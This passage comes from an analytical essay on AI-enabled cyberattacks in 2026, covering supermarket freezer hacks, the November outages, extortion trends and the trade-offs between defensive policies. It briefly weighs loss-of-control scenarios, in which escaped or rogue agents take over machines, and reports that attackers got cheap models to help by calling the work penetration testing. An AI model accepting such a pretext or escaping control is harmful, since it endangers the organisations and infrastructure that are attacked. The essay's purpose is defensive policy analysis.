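The autumn's strangest attacks were on operational technology, though there is no public evidence that AI was involved. In October, hackers took over the refrigeration controls of French supermarkets and let the stock spoil. The Paris prosecutor's office counted about 700 victims. On November 2, someone did the same to more than 50 shops in Belgium and smaller numbers in Sweden, Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Retailers said the attackers had set their freezers to 50°C (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*).

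Nobody has claimed responsibility for either wave, and different people may have been behind each. Belgium's cyber agency said it was worried about attackers' growing use of AI but did not yet know whether these attackers had used it. They may not have needed it, because the controllers were reachable from the internet and many were discontinued products that no longer received updates. Danfoss, which made some of them, had described earlier attacks on its controllers in a 2025 newsletter. These included a campaign against Russian supermarkets around the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, before ChatGPT existed, and another that hit 40 shops in Israel.

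The freezers are still relevant to the argument about catastrophe because attackers disrupted hundreds of small sites at once through the same kind of neglected equipment, without anything having to spread between sites. Repairs were slow, and a software fix couldn't speed them up. One Belgian installation company sent out technicians from 1 a.m. and found that its roughly 20 affected units needed physical changes. If there had been thousands, the number of technicians would have limited the recovery. Bahrami and colleagues describe this race between damage and repair.

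European law doesn't require manufacturers to fix old products like these, and stricter requirements don't apply until December 2027. Danfoss cited recent cybersecurity legislation as a reason to end service for its older products, because continuing that service would have brought new duties to maintain security updates. The legislation was meant to make future equipment safer, but it may have left some existing equipment without support.

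### The November outages

A widespread Microsoft 365 outage began on November 12. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for hours. Large banks had problems on November 16, and on November 17 the National Security Agency confirmed that some of its internal systems had failed during routine maintenance. The FBI had issued its ARTEX alert on the day flights stopped, and many people suspected a connection. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence of one had emerged by the evening of November 17.

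Microsoft users in 70 countries lost access to their email. US officials blamed the rush to update software. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026) explains that AI had helped organisations find flaws so quickly that their systems couldn't keep up with the fixes. President Trump gave a vaguer explanation, saying that "things happen when you put in new equipment", and dismissed the national cyber director within days.

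Gil Messing, chief of staff at the security company Check Point, doubted the official account. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*, he expected evidence of malicious intent to emerge for some of the disruptions, but he didn't provide any. His suspicion was understandable because there was a real attack that week, though that doesn't show the other failures were attacks. On November 16, hackers exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a service that companies use to improve their websites, and put malicious code on sites associated with at least 178 organisations.

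If the officials are right, the outages are evidence about defence, particularly how fast organisations can install patches before the patching itself causes harm, and not about how often attackers strike or how capable they are. Months earlier, Britain's NCSC had warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovered decades of hidden flaws, The Record reported. The NCSC's chief executive later said that Linux developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation at that point.

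An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a hospital installs 200 updates a year, and one in 200 causes a serious outage if nobody tests it first. The hospital can expect

200 × 1/200 = 1

outage a year. If a week of testing cuts the failure rate to one in 2,000, it can expect 0.1. The week's delay is then worthwhile only if the extra exposure leads to fewer than 0.9 equally harmful break-ins a year. For a website that anyone can reach, a system like exploit_agent makes a week look dangerously long. For a machine with no connection to the internet, testing first is probably the better choice.

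The Microsoft outage, like the faulty security update of 2024, gives a rough idea of what attackers could do through a shared supplier. Recovery from an attack would probably take longer, because staff wouldn't know what the attackers had changed.

### What the extortion figures show

Orange Cyberdefense, part of the French telecoms company Orange, tracks cases in which hackers steal data to sell or to demand a ransom. It counted about 1,500 in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, while the number of active hacking groups rose from 33 to 114. It counted 7,500 cases in the first nine months of 2026. Some of these attackers may have used AI tools, but Orange found no case in which AI ran the attack automatically.

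The totals can make 2026 look like a sudden jump. At the same pace, the full year would reach

7,500 × 12/9 = 10,000

cases, about 41% more than in 2025. But the average growth from 2020 to 2025 was

(7,100 / 1,500)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 36%

a year. Extortion was therefore growing only slightly faster than before, in a year when AI became far better at hacking. Charl van der Walt, who leads Orange's security research, attributes the earlier growth to factors such as professional criminal groups and cryptocurrencies, which make it easier to collect ransoms. He told Wilson that AI "is not driving the security problem" and is only revealing it.

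This is good evidence that AI agents had not taken over cybercrime by September, but weak evidence about what came next, because Orange's count stops in the month when Britain's NCSC says the marked rise began. The count also covers only extortion, so it would not include an agent that stole government secrets, or one that broke into a waterworks and waited. Figures for the last quarter of 2026 should be a much better test.

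### Are the worst cases a distraction?

Robert Lee, chief executive of the security firm Dragos (not Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute), told Wilson that the threat is "not as bad as people want to imagine" but worse than most people realise. He is one of many security professionals who think AI leaders' focus on theoretical worst cases is distracting people from AI-assisted crime and warfare. Lee thinks defenders could win, but he doesn't expect them to.

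Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry in 2017, thinks hackers mostly use tools such as ChatGPT for phishing. "Most attackers don't get points for style," he told Wilson. They won't pay to develop a zero-day if they can trick an employee into giving them a password for nothing. This fits the agencies' findings, in which agents mostly exploit default passwords, missing updates and careless settings. It also suggests that Mythos's skill at writing exploits may matter less to ordinary criminals than its reputation implies.

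Hutchins makes an exception for the most capable states, including China, Russia and the United States. He suspects that they are stockpiling advanced zero-days, and points out that outsiders see only the ones they use. His account of ordinary attackers is weak evidence about the rarest and worst attacks, because the preparations of the groups most able to cause a catastrophe are the hardest to see.

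Lee and the others have good evidence that the present harm is serious. Wilson lists intrusions into the control systems of American water utilities and a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest robbery in history and more than four times the size of the 2025 theft from Bybit. Wilson doesn't attribute the Binance theft to AI, and it was far from a catastrophe by most definitions.

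There is less evidence that talk of worst cases takes anything away from dealing with such harm. One example is the November outages, which officials attributed to botched updates. People who had heard that AI might take over the internet were presumably quicker to suspect an attack, and officials then had to spend time reassuring them. Warnings that repeatedly fail to come true could also make people ignore later ones. But fear of powerful models has also brought money to ordinary defence, as with Project Glasswing, whose partners look for flaws that ordinary criminals could exploit too.

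Lee, like the AI companies, has a commercial interest. Dragos sells protection for industrial systems, so it benefits when customers worry about current attacks on those systems.

The main reply to Lee is that a country has to prepare for a rare disaster before any damage occurs. Britain's NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years and wants organisations to invest now, according to its *Cyber chief*. Suppose, for illustration, that a waterworks needs five years to replace its old controllers and that capable attackers arrive in two. It would be exposed for three years if it started now, and for five if it waited for the first serious attack.

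This reply justifies preparing for plausible events that have a known remedy, but not spending the same amount on every imaginable disaster. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI will very probably make hostile groups faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. If so, most of the new ability will go into theft and spying, and the argument for preparing for mass destruction depends on the few people who already want it.

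### The August open letter

A group of companies tried to join the two concerns in August. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which they signed, argued that there was "a limited window" to improve defences before AI-enabled attacks became far more widespread and sophisticated, which it expected within months. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among those who signed the letter when it was published on August 27, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. More than 150 organisations eventually joined, including large banks, security companies and Hugging Face, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

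The idea of a window depends on defenders having good AI tools before most attackers do. The signatories wanted every organisation to treat defence as an urgent priority for its leaders and fix the most dangerous weaknesses first. They wanted governments to pay for security at essential services that couldn't afford it, and AI companies to provide access, funding and practical help.

The signatories' forecast has been partly right. Attacks became more widespread in the autumn, according to the British agency, but most of the known ones were not very sophisticated. The proposals are sensible, though they also suit the signatories, many of whom sell AI or security products. None of the proposals would require an AI company to slow down or withhold a model's weights. The signatories said the worldwide spread of cyber abilities could be a "net positive" because no single company should control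 the future.

### What each concern recommends

People recommend some of the same measures whether they worry about present crime, catastrophic misuse or loss of control, but their reasons and priorities differ.

| Measure | Present crime and spying | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching and less exposure to the internet | Top priority | Blocks the easy routes, but not unknown flaws | Leaves escaped agents fewer machines to take over |
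| Help for hospitals and utilities | Useful, though most losses occur elsewhere | Top priority | Limits the damage |
| Restricted access to the best models | Little effect while cheap models are good enough | Delays the most difficult attacks | Little effect on agents inside an AI company |
| Limits on open weights | Too late for models already published | Could keep stronger models from attackers | Could leave rogue agents with weaker models to run |
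| Slower development | Little effect on attacks with existing models | Gives defenders more time | Top priority |

Security experts agree on the need for basic security. The Swiss agency wants organisations to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours, and KBY Technologies reported that the British agency has advised patching within hours. Limiting the deadline to exposed systems is sensible after the November outages. The FBI says organisations should first fix weaknesses that lie on a path to something important, since agents combine several minor mistakes into a serious break-in. It also wants systems to cut off stolen accounts and infected machines automatically, with staff checking afterwards, because an agent may finish its attack before anyone reads the alert. A waterworks would need to apply this advice carefully, because a false alarm could disconnect the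 wrong machine and stop the pumps.

There is also broad support for helping hospitals and utilities, but less agreement about what kind of help they need. Someone worried about crime would start with passkeys and working backups, while someone worried about a long blackout would pay for spare equipment, separate control networks and staff who can run the plant by hand. These two concerns compete for money. A government with $100 million, for example, could help 10,000 small organisations resist phishing at $10,000 each, or prepare 100 waterworks for a long attack at $1 million each. The phishing money would probably reduce losses within a year, while the waterworks money might have produced no benefit after a decade.

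Restricting the best models would do little about ARTEX. Investigators who examined attackers' ARTEX systems found mostly Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no visible safeguards when attackers described the work as penetration testing. Britain's NCSC also blames illegal resellers of access to commercial models. Restrictions make more sense for preventing elite exploits, which may require a much better model. They also hinder defence, since a small hospital's security contractor may not get access. The August signatories wanted to expand trusted access for this reason.

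Limits on open weights would affect attackers whom restricted access doesn't, but only for future models. Nobody can recall the weights of DeepSeek's models, just as removing ARTEX didn't recall its copies. The limits would also have to apply in China, where developers publish many of the best open models. And they would take useful tools away from defenders who can't afford a commercial model or can't send private data to one. The case for limits is strongest for a model that would give attackers a large new ability, and weak for one that only matches what they already have.

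Slower AI development would do very little for a supermarket with an exposed freezer controller. Its main advocates, such as Amodei, worry about what later agents might do. It could also help against catastrophic misuse by giving utilities more time to replace old equipment, which takes years. But the extra time helps only if utilities do the work, and a slowdown at the leading companies alone would let open models catch up and shorten defenders' head start.

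Governments can divide their attention more easily than their money. Diplomats can negotiate limits on AI development while a cyber agency helps hospitals, because different people do the two jobs. A small utility with one technician can't divide the work this way. That technician should probably start by taking the controllers off the internet and changing the default passwords, since a vandal and a much more capable agent would both try to exploit those weaknesses first.
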